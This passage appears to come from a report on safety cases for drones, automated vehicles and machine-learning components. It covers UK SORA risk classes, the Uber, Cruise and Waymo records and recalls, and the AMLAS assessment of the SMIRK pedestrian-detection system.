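| 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The CAA's guidance puts villages in the row for 500 people, so the flight starts in ground risk class 4. If the operator can show that the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house, she may subtract one because buildings would shelter people, which makes the final ground risk class 3.

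The next step is to assess air risk, which has four classes, from a to d. A flowchart assigns the class according to the type of airspace and the traffic the drone might meet. The operator can try to lower the class by flying where or when there are fewer aircraft. Suppose this flight is in class b, the second lowest.

The two classes together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. In JARUS's table, ground class 3 and air class b give level II. The level determines how rigorously the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and drone design. She must also show that the drone will stay within its planned area and that she can avoid other aircraft.

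SORA grades a safety measure on how much it reduces risk and how good the evidence for it is. The overall grade, called robustness, is the lower of the two. An excellent parachute backed by weak evidence therefore counts as a weak measure. The CAA settles the SAIL before it assesses evidence for the objectives, so an operator can find out in advance what she has to prove.

Small changes to the map can have large effects. If the buffer touched the edge of a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the flight would start in class 5 and end in class 4 after the deduction for shelter. The SAIL would rise to III, and the fee would rise from £3,806 to £10,380.

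sUAS News objects that population maps can't give a reliable picture of who will be below a particular flight. A beach can fill up in an hour, while the British census takes place every ten years. The objection has some force, although operators may use their own surveys. The rows are also ten times apart, so a moderate error changes the class only near a boundary. A static map is a greater problem when a nearly empty park becomes the site of a festival.

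The same article criticizes SORA for breaking a coherent safety argument into separate pieces of evidence. SORA is partly meant to do this, because JARUS has already made the general argument and the operator supplies the evidence for her flight. An assessor can compare applications more easily, but may be less likely to notice a hazard that doesn't fit the form.

### Where the method came from

The early safety cases and SORA share a method of reasoning, the bow-tie diagram, which places a loss of control in the middle, with its possible causes on one side, the possible harm on the other, and barriers in between. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2022) describes the use of these diagrams in safety cases for particular drone operations. The first version of SORA used a generic diagram, so operators no longer had to construct their own. Bow ties are also common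 in other industries, so the resemblance doesn't prove that JARUS learned from these cases.

There is less evidence that SORA's numbers came from the early cases. Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, call the method a consensus of national authorities. They examined the first version and a draft of the second, and found little explanation of why a particular safety measure should reduce the risk class by a particular amount. Denney and Pai had worked on the Arctic case, so they knew what an individual argument involved.

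They also objected to the arithmetic. Deductions of two and one would move an operation from class 7 to class 4, but the classes were only rankings, like places in a race. Suppose each class represents ten times the risk of the one below it. A measure that cuts the risk tenfold should then lower the class by one. If the method lowers it by two, the operation will appear ten times safer than it is.

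The current British table addresses some of this criticism. Earlier versions gave flights beyond the pilot's sight a higher ground risk even if nothing else changed, which Denney and colleagues thought inconsistent. The current one uses only population, size and speed. For most rows, ten times as many people raise the class by one, so a deduction of one is equivalent to a tenfold drop in population. Someone still has to show that each measure reduces risk enough to justify its deduction.

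Individual cases didn't necessarily have better numbers. In a later NASA safety case, the same researchers estimated that ground surveillance would work 99 per cent of the time, avoidance manoeuvres 99 per cent, emergency procedures 50 per cent, an independent system for aborting the flight 99.9 per cent, and the pilot's actions 90 per cent. If all five protected against the same threat and failed independently, they would all fail together with a probability of

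0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000000005,

or once in 200 million times. But a drone can't avoid an aircraft that its surveillance has missed, so at least two of these barriers are hardly independent. The estimates themselves came from a mixture of failure data, simulations, manufacturers' specifications and cautious assumptions.

JARUS based SORA's overall safety target on crewed aviation, choosing values meant to ensure that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft do. The CAA says it is working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind those values. In the meantime, the CAA assumes that an application that follows SORA meets the target.

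The early cases seem to have helped show which questions to ask, while experts decided by agreement how much each answer should count. British officials may well have brought lessons from Operating Safety Cases to JARUS. But the CAA adopted the fundamentals of an international method, and consulted in 2024 only on how the British version would differ, rather than deriving a standard from its own files.

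The method has become more prescriptive since then. Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* describes changes the CAA published in July 2026. The CAA now recognises industry standards for parachutes and for systems that end a flight or keep a drone inside a boundary. Operators who need only a low level of containment can now declare that they comply, though the CAA had originally planned to ask them for evidence too. Manufacturers can also obtain a certificate for a drone's design, so that operators don't each have to prove the same technical facts.

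### The American rule for flights beyond sight

In the United States, the FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, describes it as a set of performance-based rules that would replace case-by-case exemptions.

The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue it.

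The main dispute is still about which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. In the Arctic case, aircraft without transponders were the main danger, and the drone's operator had to find them. Part 108 would shift some of that burden to the pilots of those aircraft. More than half of the comments in the first consultation concerned these provisions, and the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to ask for more. Years of individual approvals had not settled the question, partly because it involves deciding how to divide responsibility for avoiding collisions as well as measuring the risk of them.

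### Why drones could move to a standard method

A small drone crash can kill someone but is unlikely to kill many people. Regulators could therefore approve early operations on incomplete evidence, especially in empty places, and accept a standard method before anyone had fully validated it. They could correct the method later without having risked a disaster on the scale of a reactor accident.

Drones also fly often enough to justify a common method. sUAS News cites CAA figures for 2024 showing more than 2,500 active authorisations of the kind SORA now covers, and 55 reported accidents or serious incidents across the drone sector. The publication argues that SORA is excessive because it has found no clear evidence that a commercial multirotor drone has killed anyone in Britain, the European Union or the United States.

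That record is encouraging, but deaths are too rare to provide quick feedback. Suppose that 2,500 operators each fly 100 hours a year, for a total of 250,000 hours. By the rule of thumb from the clifftop example, a year without a death would show only that the rate was below 12 per million hours. Showing that it was below one per million would take 12 years without a death. Less serious failures are much more informative. If operators lost control once every 1,000 hours, they would have 250 cases a year to study, and most would hurt nobody. Any proposal to turn safety arguments for AI into fixed standards would need a comparable source of frequent, survivable failures.

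SORA assesses one operation at a time, so the low risk of each flight can also hide a rising number of deaths overall. At one death per million flight hours, 250,000 hours a year would lead to an average of one death every four years. If delivery companies raised the total to 25 million hours, the same rate would mean an average of 25 deaths a year.

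## Automated vehicles: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Governments usually regulate cars and drivers separately. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and the states test and license drivers. When software does the driving, neither set of rules covers how well it drives, so a car whose brakes meet every standard can still brake too late.

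The short driving test that states give people works because the examiner can assume that someone who can park also knows not to drive into a flood. Nobody can assume this about software, so the same test would be weaker evidence that software drives safely. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, as saying that about 95 per cent of the situations in which automated vehicles have accidents or disengage are routine for people.

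### What UL 4600 asks for

Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, in 2020. It requires a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Wagner and Carlan (2024) say in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that the standard prompts engineers to consider subjects they might have missed. Both work for Edge Case Research, which helps developers with safety cases, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

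UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, minimum test mileage or list of manoeuvres to pass. The developer chooses the acceptance criterion and the tests, then argues for both. Good pass marks would have been hard to write in 2020, when very few vehicles ran without a driver. The drawback is that two developers can follow the standard and reach very different levels of safety.

The standard also calls for developers to keep checking their claims after launch, using performance indicators. Suppose a developer claims that its car can avoid people crossing the road at night. A leading indicator might be how often the sensors lose track of a pedestrian, and a lagging indicator would be how many pedestrians the cars hit. The leading indicator gives an earlier warning, but someone has to show that it predicts collisions. When the software changes, the developer must also work out which parts of the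 argument the change affects.

Wagner and Carlan accept that confidence in these indicators will be low at launch because there will be little data. They would let a developer launch based on testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and a plan for feedback, but not set low standards at first and promise to fix bugs later. This is more realistic than demanding proof in advance, but an assessor still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

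### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour. A car braking hard from that speed needs about 30 metres to stop.

The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.

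Uber relied on a test driver to take over, but she was looking at her phone. The company had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017 and rarely checked whether drivers were paying attention. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

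These were ordinary hazards. People often cross roads between junctions, and it was well known that people who supervise a reliable machine stop paying attention. Uber could have tested for both on a closed track. The Tempe crash is therefore poor evidence for Leveson's worry about hazards that nobody can foresee, but it does show that even a limited trial needs a proper safety case. If that case depends on an operator being ready to intervene, the developer needs evidence that the operator will be ready.

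Uber published a safety case framework in 2019. Its top claim was that Uber's vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims supported it: that the vehicles were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. An engineer trying to support the fail-safe claim in 2018 would have had to explain why one unsupervised test driver was enough. But Uber didn't publish the full evidence for its claims, so outsiders couldn't judge whether they were true. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving project to Aurora, another developer. It had not opened a driverless service.

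### Cruise and the second movement

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had more permission than Uber did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave it a permit to deploy driverless cars in 2021. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, let it charge for night rides in San Francisco in 2022 and for rides at any hour in August 2023. Days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

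On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward to pull over while she was still underneath, and Zipper reports that it dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car, and so tried to move out of traffic. That would be sensible after most minor collisions, especially in a city where people had complained about driverless cars blocking the street. But it is very dangerous if someone is under the car, and the software needed to rule that out before moving. Boeing's assumption about the battery cells was also reasonable only in common conditions.

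Cruise's conduct after the crash did at least as much as the crash itself to end its service. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They relied on the video to show it, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not mention it themselves. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, though it did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors closed the service that December.

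An assessor can reject a weak safety case only if she sees the unfavorable evidence. California's permits let the state act quickly, about three weeks after a serious injury, but they had not revealed the assumption beforehand. Once a company has hidden one failure, its regulator has reason to doubt the rest of its safety case.

### Waymo's safety case and crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, published its approach to safety cases in 2023, but not a complete case with all its evidence. Its central claim is that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new release against them. The checks cover the vehicle's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour, and how the company runs the service. Waymo judges the risk before a release, then uses crash data to check whether the process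 is working.

Some of the earlier evidence comes from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes that humans make. But the sample contained only crashes between human drivers, so it can't show mistakes that only software would make, such as Cruise's decision to pull over.

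By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table compares its crash rates, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and treat the human rates as exact.

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Reduction, with 95% interval |
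|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | About 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | About 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo had three crashes of the most serious kind, while average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

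These intervals account for chance, but not for errors in the baseline. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. The human injury rate also varies by location, and is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

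The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

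Independent researchers using different methods also found a large reduction. They still had to use Waymo's mileage and company crash reports, and to judge which crashes counted. They couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because those companies don't disclose their miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but this doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

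### What the critics doubt

Liu told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, which is a strong objection to any claim about driving in general. Waymo's baseline leaves out freeways, so the comparison may be fair for the roads it covers, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform at 65 miles per hour.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there is nobody in the car to injure. But the lack of passengers doesn't protect pedestrians, and Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes were still 93 per cent below the human level. Waymo adds that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off were 95 per cent below the human level. Empty cars could explain some of the reduction in injuries, but hardly all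 of it.

The role of remote staff is harder to assess. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants Waymo to reveal how much these staff intervene. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The crash figures include the effect of any human help, which is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but they might not apply to a larger fleet with fewer assistants per car.

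The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Waymo uses an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still be worse than a sober professional. Miller (2026) says that a report by Impact NYC wrongly claimed that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Waymo says that no public data would allow a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. An attentive, sober driver would be a more demanding baseline, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

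### Are 275 million miles enough?

RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. It used a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb from the clifftop example, the distance needed without a death is

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo has almost driven that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Zipper reports two by January 2026, after about 127 million miles, and says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. If each crash killed one person and nobody has died since, the same standard of proof would require about 578 million miles.

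A safe fleet could also easily fail the zero-death test. A fleet that killed people at half the national rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Waymo's death rate was worse than the national average. Crashes involving Waymo's cars killed two people in 127 million miles, or about one per 64 million miles, compared with one per 80 million for American drivers. But because Waymo's rate is based on only two deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one death per 18 million miles to one per more than 500 million. The comparison is also biased against Waymo. If a seven-car crash kills one person, the national rate divides that death by the miles of all vehicles, while Raifman's method counts the whole death against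 Waymo if one of the seven cars was Waymo's.

The record doesn't yet show fewer deaths, and Waymo agrees. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that total, although its fleet is growing.

Engineers can try to shorten the wait by simulating rare dangers more often than they occur. If a certain kind of swerve happens once in 100,000 miles, 1,000 simulated swerves represent 100 million miles of exposure to it. This works only if the simulation is realistic and the engineers know how often the swerve happens. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that such methods usually depend on detailed data or validated models.

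### Software changes and recalls

Waymo combines its miles across many software releases. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a good record with the old software might be weak evidence that the new software is safe. Waymo replies that researchers often pool versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the data makes results less certain.

An earlier edition of the figures put Waymo's total at 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it added about 50.7 million in the next three months, or 557,000 a day. If the count were reset for a new release, that release would have to drive at this pace for the following lengths of time without a single event to show that it was better than the human benchmark.

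| Outcome | Miles needed without an event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.8 million | 1–2 days |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.9 million | 3–4 days |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | Under 4 weeks |
| Death | 275 million | 16 months |

In practice some crashes will happen, so the comparisons will take longer. Even so, Waymo could now restart its mileage count for injuries after a major software update, and probably for serious injuries too. It could not do this for deaths, because it would probably replace that software before the test was over.

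Some recent problems would barely have affected any of these figures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. (A software recall usually means an update, so the cars can stay on the road.) The school district in Austin had listed 19 such incidents, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

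Waymo's trouble on freeways lasted longer. By June, its cars had entered closed construction zones at least 13 times. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off freeways while it worked on a solution. After they returned, they entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall filings, adds that Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November and recorded three more cases on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country.

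The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. A car moving fast among road workers could kill several people, but the crash rate did not reveal this danger. A count of closed-lane entries was much more useful, and UL 4600 encourages this sort of indicator. The same article describes another recall after a Waymo stopped at a police officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove on into a collision.

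School buses, floods, roadworks and police officers are all familiar road hazards, covered in material for learner drivers. A developer could list them and test for them before launch, so the weakness was in the evidence that the software could handle them. Waymo was also wrong more than once about whether it had solved the problem. NHTSA is now investigating why most of the school-bus violations happened after the remedy. An assessor should be at least as sceptical of a claim that a fix works as of the original safety case.

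### What the law now requires

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation. Each country must put it into effect through its own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Both rely on a safety case, a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. The management systems must be audited, and manufacturers must show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, 2026).

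Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the acceptance criterion as the level of "a competent and careful human driver". Assessors have to interpret this standard, as they do "so far as is reasonably practicable". It also excludes drunk drivers, whose inclusion in Waymo's baseline makes that baseline easier to beat.

| Rules | Is a safety case required? | Who assesses it? | Can they refuse? |
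|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | A national approval authority | Yes, before sale |
| UN global technical regulation | Yes | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| EU rules of 2022 | In substance, through a documented safety concept and evidence | A member state's approval authority | Yes, before sale |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Act leaves the documents to detailed regulations | The transport secretary, through government agencies | Yes, and may suspend or withdraw authorisation |
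| California | Yes | The DMV | Yes, and may restrict or suspend operations |
| Current US federal law | No | Nobody before launch; NHTSA investigates defects | No, but NHTSA can order a recall |
| SELF DRIVE Act (proposed) | Yes | Disputed | Apparently not before launch |

The British Act requires safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

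California adopted its new rules in April 2026. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says that applicants must submit a structured safety case on hardware, software and readiness to operate, and test cars for at least 50,000 miles at each stage, from supervised testing to deployment. That mileage can reveal obvious faults but proves little about safety. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate of such crashes is below 60 per million miles, a limit about sixteen times the human rate in Waymo's cities, so the DMV will have to rely much more on the rest of the case.

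The rules also require companies to report their mileage, which IIHS had wanted nationally. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the department can now limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather it operates in. The freeway ban in November was one such limit. The power to impose smaller limits is useful because a regulator that can only allow or forbid a whole service may hesitate to act. Robotaxi companies still need separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

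The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to have a documented safety case and would set up a national store of crash and mileage data (PolicySoup, 2026). A House panel advanced it in February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, voted against the draft, which would limit the powers of state and local governments. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that an earlier discussion draft would let companies launch without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

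If Congress passed a law like that draft, every manufacturer would need a safety case, but California might lose its power to reject one and no federal body would gain that power. Without an assessor who can refuse permission, a safety case might still help the company's own engineers, but it would protect the public much less. The bill had stalled by July (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026). A separate House bill with a federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles cleared its committee 62 to 2 in May (Holland & Knight, 2026).

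### Better evidence, and who took the risk

Waymo's record supports the argument that people learn about a technology by using it. An early peer-reviewed comparison covered 7.1 million driverless miles. At the current benchmark rate, average human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no such crashes would have shown little. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have had 58, enough for a fairly precise comparison.

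Waymo also expanded in stages. According to IIHS, its driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. If the cars had been as dangerous as average human drivers, they would have had about four injury crashes in the first million miles. At ten times that rate, there would have been about 38, and Waymo could have stopped long before reaching a million miles. Small early trials therefore limited the harm that a mistaken safety case could cause.

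A single mistake could now do more harm. If an update made the cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers and went to the whole fleet at once, it would cause about 21 injury crashes a day. Waymo normally has one every two or three days, so it would notice very quickly, but only after about 20 of these crashes. It would make sense to try each major update on a small part of the fleet first.

Unlike passengers, the people around the cars have not chosen to take part in these trials. Neither Herzberg nor the pedestrian in San Francisco had agreed to help Uber or Cruise test their software. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car slowed from 17 miles per hour to less than six and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. That comparison depends on the company's own model of what a human would have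 done, and federal investigators are still examining the crash.

Waymo calculates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. If its estimate for average drivers is about right, that is a real benefit, and much of it goes to people outside the cars. Nobody could have known in 2020 how large the benefit would be. Uber and Cruise also put cars on public roads hoping to improve safety eventually, and people in Tempe and San Francisco were hurt before either company had a safety record comparable to Waymo's.

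## Machine-learning components: a pedestrian-detection system

Crash records such as Waymo's describe whole vehicles and the service around them. A developer also has to argue that the vehicle's parts are safe, including machine-learning components, which are trained on examples.

Conventional software standards assume that engineers write requirements for what a program should do, then write code to meet them. Under DO-178C, the aircraft software guidance, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If a test fails, a programmer can look for the faulty line.

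Engineers build a pedestrian detector by collecting thousands of images, marking the people in them, and running a training program that adjusts millions of numbers until the output mostly agrees with the marks. None of those numbers means "pedestrian", and, unlike in conventional software, no line of code traces to a requirement to detect one. The code would look much the same if the detector had learned to find something else, so flawless code doesn't show that it detects pedestrians. If the detector misses people in bright sunlight, engineers may have to gather more sunlit images and train it again, without knowing exactly what else will change.

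The requirement is also hard to specify. It is unclear, for example, whether "detect pedestrians" covers a child on a scooter or a person lying in the road. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they specify. They think it would be very hard to write even a credible set of safety requirements for an open environment. Developers often use the training data in place of the missing specification, but dangerous events are rare, so the data may contain few of them.

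ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with faults, but a detector may overlook a pedestrian without having a fault in this sense. Burton and McDermid (2023) explain in *Closing the gaps* that a newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Developers following ISO 21448 search for conditions that expose such weaknesses and argue that few unknown ones remain, but the standard doesn't define how few is acceptable.

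### The stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York devised AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for producing a safety case for a learned component. In each stage, the developer does certain tasks, records the results, and fits them into a ready-made pattern of claims and arguments.

The developer starts from the hazard analysis for the whole system and decides what the component must do to control the risk. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component might have to identify any pedestrians on or near the crossing. AMLAS assumes that the whole system's safety requirements are correct, so a separate safety case has to show that they are.

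The next stage turns this into measurable requirements, such as identifying people with at least 93 per cent accuracy, whatever their pose. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such figures don't measure safety directly. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 70 mph sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, but each counts as one error.

The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. Developers use one set of data to train the model and another for their own tests. A third set is for verification. The people who collect it should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they should keep the data hidden from the developers.

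In the training stage, the developer usually produces several candidate models, picks one and records why. Independent engineers then verify it by testing, by mathematical proof, or both. A proof might show that the model's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, but this is little evidence of how well the model performs in rain. In the deployment stage, the developer installs the model, tests the complete system, and plans for wrong outputs and for assumptions that stop being true.

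AMLAS prescribes a lot of work but doesn't set a minimum accuracy for a pedestrian detector or a minimum number of images, so the developer has to choose and defend these numbers.

### SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that the team built for the purpose. The team, from Swedish research institutes and engineering companies, believes this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not invented it. Uber and Waymo published outlines of their safety cases, but this team released its code, 185 gigabytes of data and the evidence for all 34 items that AMLAS requires. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team says that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

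SMIRK assists a human driver by braking for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector examines the camera image for a pedestrian. The detector is YOLOv5, a freely available neural network, in a version with about 7.5 million parameters. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

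The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This could be fatal too, and the driver could not counteract it. The check for unfamiliar inputs is meant to prevent ghost braking.

Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operating limits narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the requirements apply to pedestrians within 80 metres.

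One requirement is that SMIRK identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy. The team took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and says it validated the figure for SMIRK through a feasibility analysis and system tests. The team did not derive the figure from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. An assessor could therefore check whether SMIRK met the requirement, but would have trouble deciding whether it was strict enough.

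The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes. Each figure went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. The training data contained only three of the figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a businessman. They also included some images of cylinders, so that the detector would learn that not every object is a person. For verification, engineers from a company that had not developed the model used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. These were the results:

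| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

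The percentages are shares of all the images, including some without a pedestrian. In the images that do contain a pedestrian, the complete system found 98 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and missed 3.4 per cent within 50 metres.

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the check. In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the engineers tested against a limit of 3 per cent. With the check, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit. One of the figures may be a misprint, and an assessor would need to know which limit is correct.

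The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK began braking as soon as it should have in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking made almost no difference. In 13 scenarios with shapes, SMIRK never braked. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

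From all this, the safety case concludes that the pedestrian component meets its safety requirements within the operating limits.

### The construction worker

The check reduced false detections but made SMIRK miss more people. Within 50 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional images. No construction worker had appeared in the training data, so the check probably rejected his clothing as unfamiliar.

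Borg and colleagues do not give a separate miss rate for the worker within 50 metres, but their counts allow an estimate. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 87,012 images of pedestrians within 50 metres should show him, or roughly 29,000. SMIRK missed him in about 2,600 of those:

2,600 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 9 per cent.

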